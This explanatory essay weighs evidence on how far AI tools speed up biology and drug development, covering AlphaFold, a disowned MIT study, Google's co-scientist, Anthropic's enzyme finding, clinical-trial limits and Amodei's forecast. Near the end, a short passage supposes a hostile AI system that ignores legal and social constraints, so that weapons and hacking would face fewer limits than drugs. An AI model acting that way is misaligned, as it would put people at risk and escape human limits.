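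### AlphaFold and the work of structural biologists

AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. Structural biologists determine these shapes by experiment, which can take months or years, and a prediction helps them interpret their measurements. When X-rays scatter from a protein crystal, detectors record the strength of each reflection but not the relative timing of the waves. A good prediction can provide a first estimate of that timing, but it does not help grow the crystal, which is often the slowest step.

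*AlphaFold two years on* (2024), by Google DeepMind staff, reports a search of the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of experimental structures. The search found about 850 entries up to January 2023 from papers that used AlphaFold. The archive gains more than 10,000 entries a year, so this was under 6% of those added in the year and a half after AlphaFold's release. The count shows that experimenters adopted AlphaFold quickly, but not that it saved them time, because they might have solved the same structures just as fast without it.

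*The Role of AI in Facilitating Interdisciplinary Collaboration* (2025) uses an event study to estimate AI's effect on how often structural biologists worked with computer scientists, relative to 2019. An event study follows a group year by year before and after an event and assumes that, without the event, the group would have developed in parallel with a comparison group. The estimated effect was not significant in 2020, and it declined from 2022 to 2024. The researchers attribute the decline to easier versions of the software, which biologists could run themselves. They attribute the lack of a significant effect in 2020 to publication delays, but biologists could not use the program widely until its release in 2021, so a significant effect in 2020 would have been a reason to distrust the method.

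Studying a whole profession has an advantage over comparing keen adopters with everyone else, but the results here are harder to interpret because the pandemic began in the same year and many structural biologists turned to coronavirus proteins. In any case, collaboration is not a measure of time saved.

Google DeepMind has also publicised an analysis by the Innovation Growth Lab, a research group that studies innovation policy. The analysis found that researchers who use AlphaFold 2 submit over 40% more new experimental structures. This is much closer to a measure of time saved, but each structure may still take as long to determine as before. Laboratories that adopted AlphaFold early may also have been growing or better funded, which could explain some of the difference.

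### Output among scientists who adopt AI

Larger studies have the same selection problem. In a 2026 paper in *Nature*, Hao, Xu, Li and Evans analysed 41.3 million research papers in the natural sciences and used a language model to identify those that involved AI. Scientists who did such research published 3.02 times as many papers as those who did not, received 4.84 times as many citations and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier.

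A ratio of three is far larger than anything in the randomised trial, and most of it could exist even if AI had no effect. Large, well-funded teams publish more and can more easily hire someone who knows machine learning. A scientist who publishes many papers also has more chances for one of them to involve AI. The number of papers is also a poor measure of progress. Hao and colleagues found that the range of topics scientists studied shrank by nearly 5% with the adoption of AI, so some of the additional papers may cover the same ground.

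To correct for selection, researchers can compare each scientist's output before and after adoption. This removes lasting differences between people, such as talent, but not changes that coincide with adoption, such as a new grant that pays for both the software and two more assistants. The comparison also requires knowing when each person started using AI. According to R&D World, a November 2025 survey of 150 bench scientists by the software company Sapio Sciences found that 45% used public AI tools through personal accounts. An employer's records would count many of them as non-users, which would make the measured benefit too small.

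### The disowned study of 1,018 scientists

Introducing an AI tool to a company's scientists in random order would solve most of these problems. In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a second-year doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), posted *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (Toner-Rodgers 2024), in which he claimed to have found such a case. He described the randomised introduction of a materials discovery tool to 1,018 scientists at a large, unnamed US firm.

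He reported that scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials, and that patent filings rose by 39% and product innovation by 17%. The tool supposedly automated 57% of the work of generating ideas, leaving scientists to judge the model's suggestions. He wrote that the best researchers nearly doubled their output because they could pick out promising candidates, while the bottom third gained little and others wasted resources testing false positives. He also reported that 82% of the scientists were less satisfied with their work.

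The Wall Street Journal, Nature and The Atlantic covered the paper, according to Futurism's *More than just embarrassing*. The prominent MIT economists David Autor and Daron Acemoglu praised it, and Acemoglu, who had just won a Nobel prize, called it "fantastic". The paper claimed to use the design that economists trust most, on a question for which nobody else had data. Its results were also easy to believe. The gain shrank from materials to products, as one would expect if the tool helped only with the first stage, and many chemists would have recognised the complaint about false positives.

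TechCrunch's *MIT disavows doctoral student paper on AI’s productivity benefits*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that a computer scientist with experience in materials science raised doubts about the paper with Acemoglu and Autor in January 2025. They took the concerns to MIT, which began an internal review in early February.

MIT published the outcome of its review on 16 May 2025 in *Assuring an accurate research record*. The university said it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" or in the truth of the research. It asked for the preprint to be withdrawn, contacted the journal to which Toner-Rodgers had submitted the paper, and said that he was no longer at MIT. Privacy law and university policy keep the review confidential, so MIT has not explained what was wrong with the data. Acemoglu and Autor added that nobody should rely on the findings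 in academic or public discussion. They went public because they feared the paper was affecting projections about AI and science.

They had reason to worry, because the paper had spread well beyond economics. The documents on the case in Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* include a March 2025 Congressional Research Service report on how generative AI is changing work. That report came out after MIT had begun its review and seven weeks before the public statement.

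The paper's withdrawal removed the support for all its figures and for its claim that the best scientists gain the most. For estimates of speed, the most important of these figures was the 17% rise in product innovation, because it was the best-known figure linking AI in discovery to products inside one company. The withdrawal does not show that such tools have no effect. Separate evidence still supports the point about false positives, since chemists who tested computed crystals by arc melting got a new compound from only three of 34 candidates. But anyone who used the paper's figures for AI's effect on materials research needs another source, and no comparable trial has replaced it.

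### Google's AI co-scientist and the work of a decade

Two comparisons between days of computing and years of human research are well known. In February 2025 Google introduced its AI co-scientist, in which several programs based on its Gemini language model propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, tried it on a question his group had worked on for about a decade.

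The group studies pieces of DNA that spread between bacteria with the help of phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. These pieces build their own protein shells but lack the tails they need to enter a new cell. The researchers wanted to know how nearly identical pieces had ended up in many different species. They had found, but not yet published, that a shell can attach tails from phages that infect other species, which lets the DNA enter those species. Google's system was given the question and some background, and after two days it ranked the same explanation first.

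Ten years is more than 1,800 times as long as two days, but the two periods cover different work. In 2023 Penadés's group had published a paper showing that the pieces take their tails from phages. According to New Scientist, the researchers had given this paper to the system. Penadés told the magazine that the parts of the answer had all been published separately and that the AI had put them together. The remaining step was to drop the assumption that a piece can use only tails made in its own cell.

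The group's decade of work therefore produced much of the material that the system worked from, as well as the experiments showing that the explanation is correct. The group also knew that its question had an interesting answer, and an outsider starting in 2015 would not have known to ask it. Penadés told the BBC that having the hypothesis at the start would have saved years. That is plausible, because researchers can lose a long time to a wrong assumption, but it is an estimate of time the group might have saved, and the group would still have had to do the experiments.

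### Anthropic's enzyme system and four years in Copenhagen

Anthropic opened a biology laboratory in the spring of 2026 and announced the laboratory's first result on 23 September in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026). The company said its scientists had given the AI "only high-level direction". They had asked Claude to look for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA.

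About 950 copies of Claude worked on a database of DNA sequences for 21 hours. They found more than 200,000 reverse transcriptase genes and picked 20 for a closer look, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. One copy noticed an odd arrangement in very large phages, with a row of repeated DNA units and a gene for a second, unknown protein next to a reverse transcriptase gene. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues report in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that each unit is about 200 nucleotides (DNA letters) long and that the repeats are highly active when such a phage infects a bacterium.

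The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* reports that earlier studies had identified the enzyme, and that Anthropic's claim concerns the repeats and the second protein.

Anthropic estimates that the search would have taken an experienced scientist weeks to months. If all 950 copies of Claude ran for the whole 21 hours, they worked for almost 20,000 hours, or about ten working years for one person. By Anthropic's estimate, Claude used far more working time than an expert would have, and the search was quick because so many copies ran at once. This parallel approach works well for a database that can be divided into thousands of parts, but much less well for experiments that depend on one another.

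Days after the announcement, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his group already knew the system. He told elDiarioAR, in *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le robó sus ideas*, that the group had identified these sequences in 2022. It had not published them in a journal or as a preprint, but he had used Claude extensively in his research and given it drafts of his doctoral thesis. *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, The Insider's summary of a New York Times report, adds that the group found the associated RNA molecules more than a year ago, in the same 2022 experimental data that Claude had used.

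Mestre says he cannot prove that Claude drew on his work. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, he thinks it more likely that Anthropic's biologists knew more and guided the search more closely than the announcement implies. According to The Insider, Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, that it did not train Claude on users' conversations, and that its biologists cannot access them.

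Yoon and colleagues offer some evidence that Claude found the repeats in the data. Its work records show that it examined the DNA sequences directly and recognised the repeats, and the researchers traced this to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. This makes it less likely that Claude was simply reproducing the thesis, but the thesis could still have influenced where it looked. Outsiders cannot settle this by repeating the search with a model trained before Mestre shared his drafts, because he has been using Anthropic's models for three years and models that old are much weaker. Anthropic could search its training data for his text and let an independent person check the result.

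Comparing 21 hours with four years does not measure the time saved, whichever account is right. If Mestre's drafts reached the model, the 21 hours depended on his four years of work. If they did not, his group had still seen the sequences four years earlier, and it spent those years studying them as well as finding them. The right baseline would be the time his group took to first notice the system, but nobody has reported it.

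Neither group's work has led to a practical use. Anthropic's researchers have not determined what the system does, and Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota said, according to Scripps News, that the results "don't demonstrate gene editing". Amodei told the UN Security Council that the finding was preliminary but might be a new gene-editing mechanism. Mestre rejects the comparison with CRISPR, the bacterial system behind today's gene editing.

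CRISPR shows how long the steps after a discovery can take. Researchers first noticed its repeats in 1987, and a regulator first approved a medicine based on it in 2023, 36 years later. If finding the repeats had taken a day instead of a year, the path to the medicine would have been only about 3% shorter. A similar system would probably take less time now, because biologists know what to look for.

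Working out what the system does depends on choosing good experiments, and AI models are weaker at this than at searching. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), a test from the company Gamow Labs, gave five AI agents the records of 20 real laboratory projects up to a point where the scientists had to decide what to do next. The agents interpreted past results well, but the best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met only about 41% of the criteria for choosing the next step. The criteria were based on what each laboratory decided, so an agent could lose points for a different but equally good choice. No people took the test for comparison. Astra took a median of five minutes per decision and Opus about 35, a difference that matters little if the chosen experiment takes a week.

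## Whether results from early AI tools carry over to more capable systems

Companies and laboratories have so far timed AI tools that do narrow jobs, such as ranking proteins, proposing molecules and crystals, or choosing the next recipe. Amodei's forecast is about a system that does everything a biologist does, including running experiments through robots or people and inventing new ways to measure things. He says people most often misread it as a claim about software for analysing data. A modest saving from the early tools therefore doesn't directly refute his forecast. How much it counts against the forecast depends on why the slow stages were slow.

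### Where the slow months went

Companies report that AI made drug design three or four times faster, but the time to approval hardly changed because most of it went on trials, recruitment and waiting for decisions. Applying this result to later systems assumes that the same stages would still be needed and would take just as long, even if AI were far better at designing drugs.

The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work* (2026), by a law professor and a developer of biological drugs, discusses the promise that an Anthropic model would help researchers design drugs ten times faster. If the whole process from idea to pharmacy sped up that much, it would take little more than one year instead of 10 to 15. But if only the design stages in Eli Lilly's model of drug development become ten times faster, the total falls from 13.5 years to about 9.5, a speedup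 of 1.4 times.

Some of the other stages are more likely to keep their length than others. Insilico's schedule for rentosertib allows 115 months from naming the candidate to approval in China. A patient has to spend 12 weeks on the drug in Phase IIa and 52 weeks in Phase III, about 15 months in total. Animal studies and the stepwise dose increases in Phase I add some more, so biology sets a minimum of perhaps two years for this drug. Most of the other seven or eight years went, or will go, on finding patients, raising money, negotiating with regulators and preparing documents, and biology doesn't fix how long those take.

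### Amodei's limits and his tenfold guess

Amodei lists five things that limit what more intelligence can achieve:

- the speed of the outside world, since cells, animals, machines and people take time to respond;
- missing data, as in particle physics, where he doubts that even superintelligent physicists would get much further without a bigger accelerator;
- intrinsic complexity, as in chaotic systems, where far more computing power extends a prediction only slightly;
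- constraints from humans, such as the legal requirements for clinical trials;
- physical laws, such as the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information.

He expects a capable system to get around some of these limits over time, for example by inventing laboratory tests that replace animal experiments.

His tenfold figure comes from an argument about major discoveries, which are usually new ways to measure or alter living things. He estimates that biology produces about one a year and that they drive more than half of its progress. He thinks they could come at least ten times as often if there were more highly talented researchers. One of his reasons is that the same few people tend to make them, which suggests skill rather than luck. Another is that many could have come years earlier. Biologists knew of CRISPR in bacteria from the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a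 general tool for editing genes. He also believes that most of these discoveries don't depend on one another, so many copies of an AI could pursue them at once.

Dario Amodei predicts that AI could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years, a tenfold speedup. This assumes that nearly all other progress follows from the major discoveries. If those discoveries drive only half of progress, and only they come ten times as fast, biology as a whole would move 5.5 times as fast (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1), and the same 5 to 10 years would bring about 28 to 55 years of progress. Scientists who make several major discoveries may also owe part of their record to better funding and equipment, which extra intelligence would not supply.

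The CRISPR example is stronger. The first approved medicine came 36 years after the repeats were first seen. Without the 25-year delay, it would have taken about 11 years, a speedup of 3.3. No drug-design tool has come close to that speedup, but 11 years is still longer than the window in his forecast.

He limits the speedup to tenfold because experiments take a fixed time and researchers need a certain number of rounds to learn what they can't deduce. Running projects in parallel doesn't shorten that sequence. If a cure needs *k* tries in sequence and each takes time *d*, it takes at least *k* × *d*. At one year per drug, which he expects for very effective ones, ten years allow ten tries. Rentosertib took 42 months to go from candidate to the end of Phase IIa, the first point at which researchers could learn whether it helped patients. At that pace, ten years allow fewer than three tries,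 even if design takes no time. The forecast therefore depends heavily on human testing becoming shorter.

### The "normal technology" view

Kapoor and Narayanan, two Princeton researchers, start from a similar list of limits but forecast much slower change. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to transform society as electricity did, through a long series of adjustments. *Lab vs. Life*, Second Thoughts' analysis of the essay, quotes their estimate that the large effects will unfold "on the timescale of decades". Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish four stages, each with its own speed limit: inventing a method, building products from it, individuals learning to use them, and organisations and laws adapting. In slides that the World Bank published, Narayanan compares the last stage to the electrification of factories, which required companies to change how they worked. He also uses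 self-driving cars, which took decades, to show that slow adoption holds back invention when a system has to learn by doing.

In their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, Kapoor and Narayanan explain why they don't expect better AI to remove these limits. Many of the limits lie outside the AI system, so it can't overcome them by improving its own design. Both expect capabilities to keep rising, and say that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change readers' minds.

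That position is consistent but hard to test. They describe their core claim as weak and, to many readers, almost tautological, and they give no figure for any particular field. Drug development three times as fast as today's would fit the claim about as well as development 1.1 times as fast. They also say they do not know what would follow the world of advanced AI they describe, so their view is less of a prediction about the most powerful systems than its critics often assume.

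In early 2026, Amodei answered the argument about slow adoption in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He expects AI to spread faster than any earlier technology, though not instantly, and pointed to Anthropic's revenue, which had grown about tenfold a year since 2023. But customers can buy software without a clinical trial, so revenue growth is weak evidence of how fast medicines will arrive. Amodei also gave slower examples from medicine, saying that COVID vaccines took a year and a half to reach everyone and that polio persists after half a century of vaccination.

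Some readers think both sides are too cautious about later systems. A commenter in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, doubts that anyone can confidently rule out ways round most of Amodei's limits. A reader on the site of Asimov Press, which publishes essays on biology, argues that the slow feedback in today's trials is barely relevant to a world with a century of progress in a decade. The reader cites the mathematician John von Neumann, who discovered no drugs but helped to develop the computers that later contributed to many. That contribution took decades and the work of many other people, so it is better evidence that great ability matters to medicine than that it brings quick results. Nobody can rule out an unknown way round a limit, but people have proposed several specific ways that already have some track record.

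### Better targets and stronger drugs

A system that chose better targets would raise the share of drugs that succeed. The geneticist Ruxandra Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026), argues that this would not make trials faster, because a drug's chance of working is separate from the time needed to test it. She criticises Amodei for predicting one-year trials in the Patel interview, but in Patel's transcript, Patel supposes a year and Amodei says only that trials will go "much faster than we're used to, but not infinitely fast". Amodei's essay does give about a year from end to end for a very effective drug, so her criticism still applies to his view.

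Teslo's best evidence comes from osteoporosis, which weakens bones, mostly in women after menopause. Researchers can reproduce it well in rats by removing the ovaries, and 83.7% of Phase III trials for osteoporosis succeed, compared with 57.8% across all diseases. Yet the trials enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people, follow them for three to five years and cost $500 million to $1 billion, because researchers have to wait for enough fractures to compare the groups. Only two candidates remain in late-stage development. Teslo blames the cost, though cheap older drugs probably also make a new one less profitable.

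Better selection could still produce far more medicines. In the Eli Lilly model, 11.7% of drugs that enter Phase I reach the market. If all of them did, the same number of trials would yield 8.5 times as many drugs, close to Amodei's tenfold figure. The lead time would not change, so even if design were instant, the extra drugs would start to arrive after nine years, near the end of his window.

The early tools offer little guidance on whether AI can identify the right biology for a drug to target, because their makers mostly used them for other tasks. A contributor from a biotechnology company argues in European Biotechnology that AI work concentrates on refining compounds, although most drugs fail because the biology behind them was wrong. The few Phase II results for AI-discovered drugs don't settle the question either.

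Jack Scannell, who built the model of laboratory tests with Bosley, places the constraint earlier than Teslo does, in the tests that decide which drugs reach patients. According to Decoding Bio's *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, he thinks that training AI on data from poor biological models produces more wrong answers per second. His view leaves more room for a better system to help, since it could design better tests. But Scannell, Bosley and colleagues (2022) note in *Predictive validity in drug discovery* that the improvements that matter are rarely practical to measure, so it might not be clear that an AI had made one until its drugs had gone through trials.

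Stronger drugs are the better answer to Teslo because they connect her two variables. A trial that counts fractures in two equal groups needs about 31/(ln *h*)² fractures for an 80% chance of a clear result, where *h* is the fracture rate on the drug divided by the rate on the comparison treatment. The trial needs about 250 fractures if the drug cuts the fracture rate by 30%, but only about 22 if it cuts the rate by 70%. If 1% of patients on the comparison treatment have a fracture each year, a trial with 10,000 people takes about three years to record 250 fractures, while a trial with 6,000 people takes about seven months to record 22.

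However well a drug works, trials must also include enough people to test its safety. If none of *n* people on a drug has a particular side effect, researchers can be 95% confident that its true rate is below about 3/*n*. Ruling out a side effect that harms one patient in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 people on the drug. Regulators would also want years of data on a pill that people take for years. No early AI drug has shown an unusually large benefit in a trial that could establish one.

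Amodei cites the COVID mRNA vaccines as an example of strong drugs with a fast path. They took nine months, though he thinks two would have been enough. High infection rates during the pandemic also helped the trials gather enough cases quickly.

### Predictions in place of trials

Regulators have accepted predictions instead of some trials. Under a 2002 rule, the FDA can use animal studies as evidence that a drug works, but only if testing this in people would be unethical or impractical. It approved the smallpox drug tecovirimat this way in 2018. Companies still have to test such drugs for safety in people. For biosimilars, which are near copies of complex biological medicines, laboratory instruments can compare the copy with the original so closely that a further trial of whether it works adds little. The Petrie-Flom Center article reports that the FDA increasingly accepts this, though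 one of the article's two writers develops biosimilars and has argued for the change. Prediction works for biosimilars because patients have already taken an almost identical medicine. For a drug with a mechanism that nobody has tested in people, such as a new approach to Alzheimer's disease, the same writers hold that an algorithm's prediction cannot replace a trial, however high its confidence.

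A smaller step is to measure something that changes sooner than the outcome patients care about. Trials of bone drugs could measure bone density instead of waiting for fractures, but getting bone density accepted as a substitute took 12 years. Teslo found that three obstacles outside the science caused the delay. The data were scattered among companies, nobody had a strong reason to pay for work that would benefit every competitor, and the regulator's procedure was long and unclear. AI could speed up the analysis, but these obstacles would remain. At the same pace, an effort begun at the start of Amodei's window would finish after it closed.

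Private investment tends to be higher where regulators accept early measures. Teslo cites a 2015 study of cancer research which found that blood cancers attracted 112% more private investment than solid tumours. About 92% of blood cancer approvals used such measures, compared with about half for solid tumours. Blood cancers may also be easier to treat, so the measures may not explain the whole gap.

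Predictions would also need data from people to replace trials more widely. Most AI systems for drug development learn from laboratory and animal experiments, and Teslo points out that only trials can supply the missing human data. A more capable system might learn more from each trial, but it could not start improving until those slow trials were finished.

### Parallel work and fewer attempts

A million copies of an AI could work on thousands of diseases at once. Copies can already search databases in parallel, as Claude's did for Anthropic's enzyme system, but each extra project that reaches trials needs patients, staff and money. Formation Bio's *Uneven Frontiers* reports that the number of drugs in development has doubled while the FDA still approves several dozen new ones a year (50 in 2024). Formation Bio has an interest in this comparison because its business is using AI to speed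 up trials (Perrigo 2026, *AI Could Reshape Clinical Trials—and the Business of Pharma*). Drugs also take most of a decade to get through trials, so some of the extra approvals may still be on the way. Amodei himself told Patel that he worries about the approval system because he expects AI to discover drugs faster than the pipeline can process them.

The good evidence that AI can reduce the number of attempts comes only from work where each attempt is quick. Chemists working with AI made far fewer compounds per drug, and self-driving laboratories usually needed fewer experiments than the methods they were compared with. Nobody has shown that a drug programme using AI needs fewer attempts in human trials, where each attempt takes years. In the LabBench test, AI agents were also weak at choosing a laboratory project's next step, the skill that would save whole rounds of experiments.

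Changing the rules has a better record than any of these. In Australia, most early trials can begin once an ethics committee approves them and the company notifies the regulator, without waiting for a separate review. Teslo reports, based on informal interviews with industry leaders, that sites there start dosing patients about twice as fast as in the United States. Insilico gave rentosertib to its first volunteers in an Australian study. A capable AI might persuade governments to adopt such rules, but governments can also do it without AI. Century of Bio's *AI Versus Eroom's Law* summarises Teslo's position as saying that policy can probably do more than technology.

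### Technologies that need no trials

Arguments about AI takeover mostly concern weapons, software and machines, which don't need patient trials or regulatory approval, so drugs are a poor guide to them. Some materials are a better guide. The table shows how long each product took after its design was finished.

| Product | Time after design | Trials in people | Certification or approval |
|---|---|---|---|
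| Rentosertib | 115 months (planned) | yes | yes |
| M54 steel | about 100 months | no | yes |
| Gorilla Glass 3 | about 18 months | no | no |
| Microsoft and PNNL's battery | under 9 months, to a prototype | no | no |
| Microsoft's coolant | under 4 months, to a prototype | no | no |

Without outside approval, the time falls from about a decade to a year and a half for a product on sale, and to months for a prototype. Five cases are too few to establish a rule. Corning was also improving an existing glass, and the battery's electrolyte conducted poorly. A weapon for a surprise attack would have to work reliably, which would require testing that these prototypes had not undergone. Some weapons also depend on scarce materials that faster design does not provide, such as the enriched uranium in nuclear weapons.

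Amodei's list of limits supports the same conclusion. He includes legal and social constraints because an AI that shares human values would respect them. A hostile system, or a person using one, would not, and only the other four limits would hold them back. Even those are weak for software, because a program can run thousands of tests in the time one mouse experiment takes. Records from drug and materials research are therefore almost no guide to hacking.

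Kapoor and Narayanan accept part of this. In a May 2026 essay, they write that an attacker doesn't have to go through slow organisational adoption to cause harm. Their relative optimism about misuse depends on whether defenders gain as much from AI as attackers do, and on society's ability to prepare. The slow stages can even help an attacker, because a new medicine developed as a defence has to pass the trials and review that the attacker skipped.

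### How far a modest result should move an estimate

Bayes' rule gives a way to weigh the early results:

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if it is false)

Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that, within ten years of powerful AI, a typical drug will take about a year to go from idea to approval. They then learn that early tools shortened the whole path by a factor of about 1.1 to 1.3. Because those tools worked mainly on design, a modest speedup was likely either way, with a probability of perhaps 80% if the prediction is true and 95% if it is false. Their estimate should therefore fall only slightly, from 30% to about 27%.

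The same evidence counts strongly against a different claim, that design tools like today's make the whole path several times shorter. If that were true, a result this modest would be perhaps 5% likely, so seeing it would lower a 30% belief in the claim to about 2%. These probabilities are invented, but any reasonable choice of numbers would leave a gap between the two answers.

Results from the proposed workarounds would be stronger evidence. The clearest evidence would be the Phase II success rate of drugs whose targets a much stronger AI had chosen. Suppose about 140 such programmes, enough to detect a rise from 29% to 40%, showed no improvement. That result might be 30% likely if the one-year claim is true and 90% likely if it is false, so it would lower the claim's probability from 30% to 13%. If a drug with an untested mechanism went from design to ordinary approval in two years, outside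 an emergency, that would raise the probability a lot.

Evidence of this kind takes years to arrive. Insilico's software chose rentosertib's target in 2019, so the best-documented case involves AI that is seven years old. If a company names a candidate designed with the systems of October 2026 and the drug then moves at rentosertib's pace, it will finish Phase IIa in about April 2030 and be approved in about May 2036. Changes in trial rules, or in what regulators accept as evidence, will show up much sooner.
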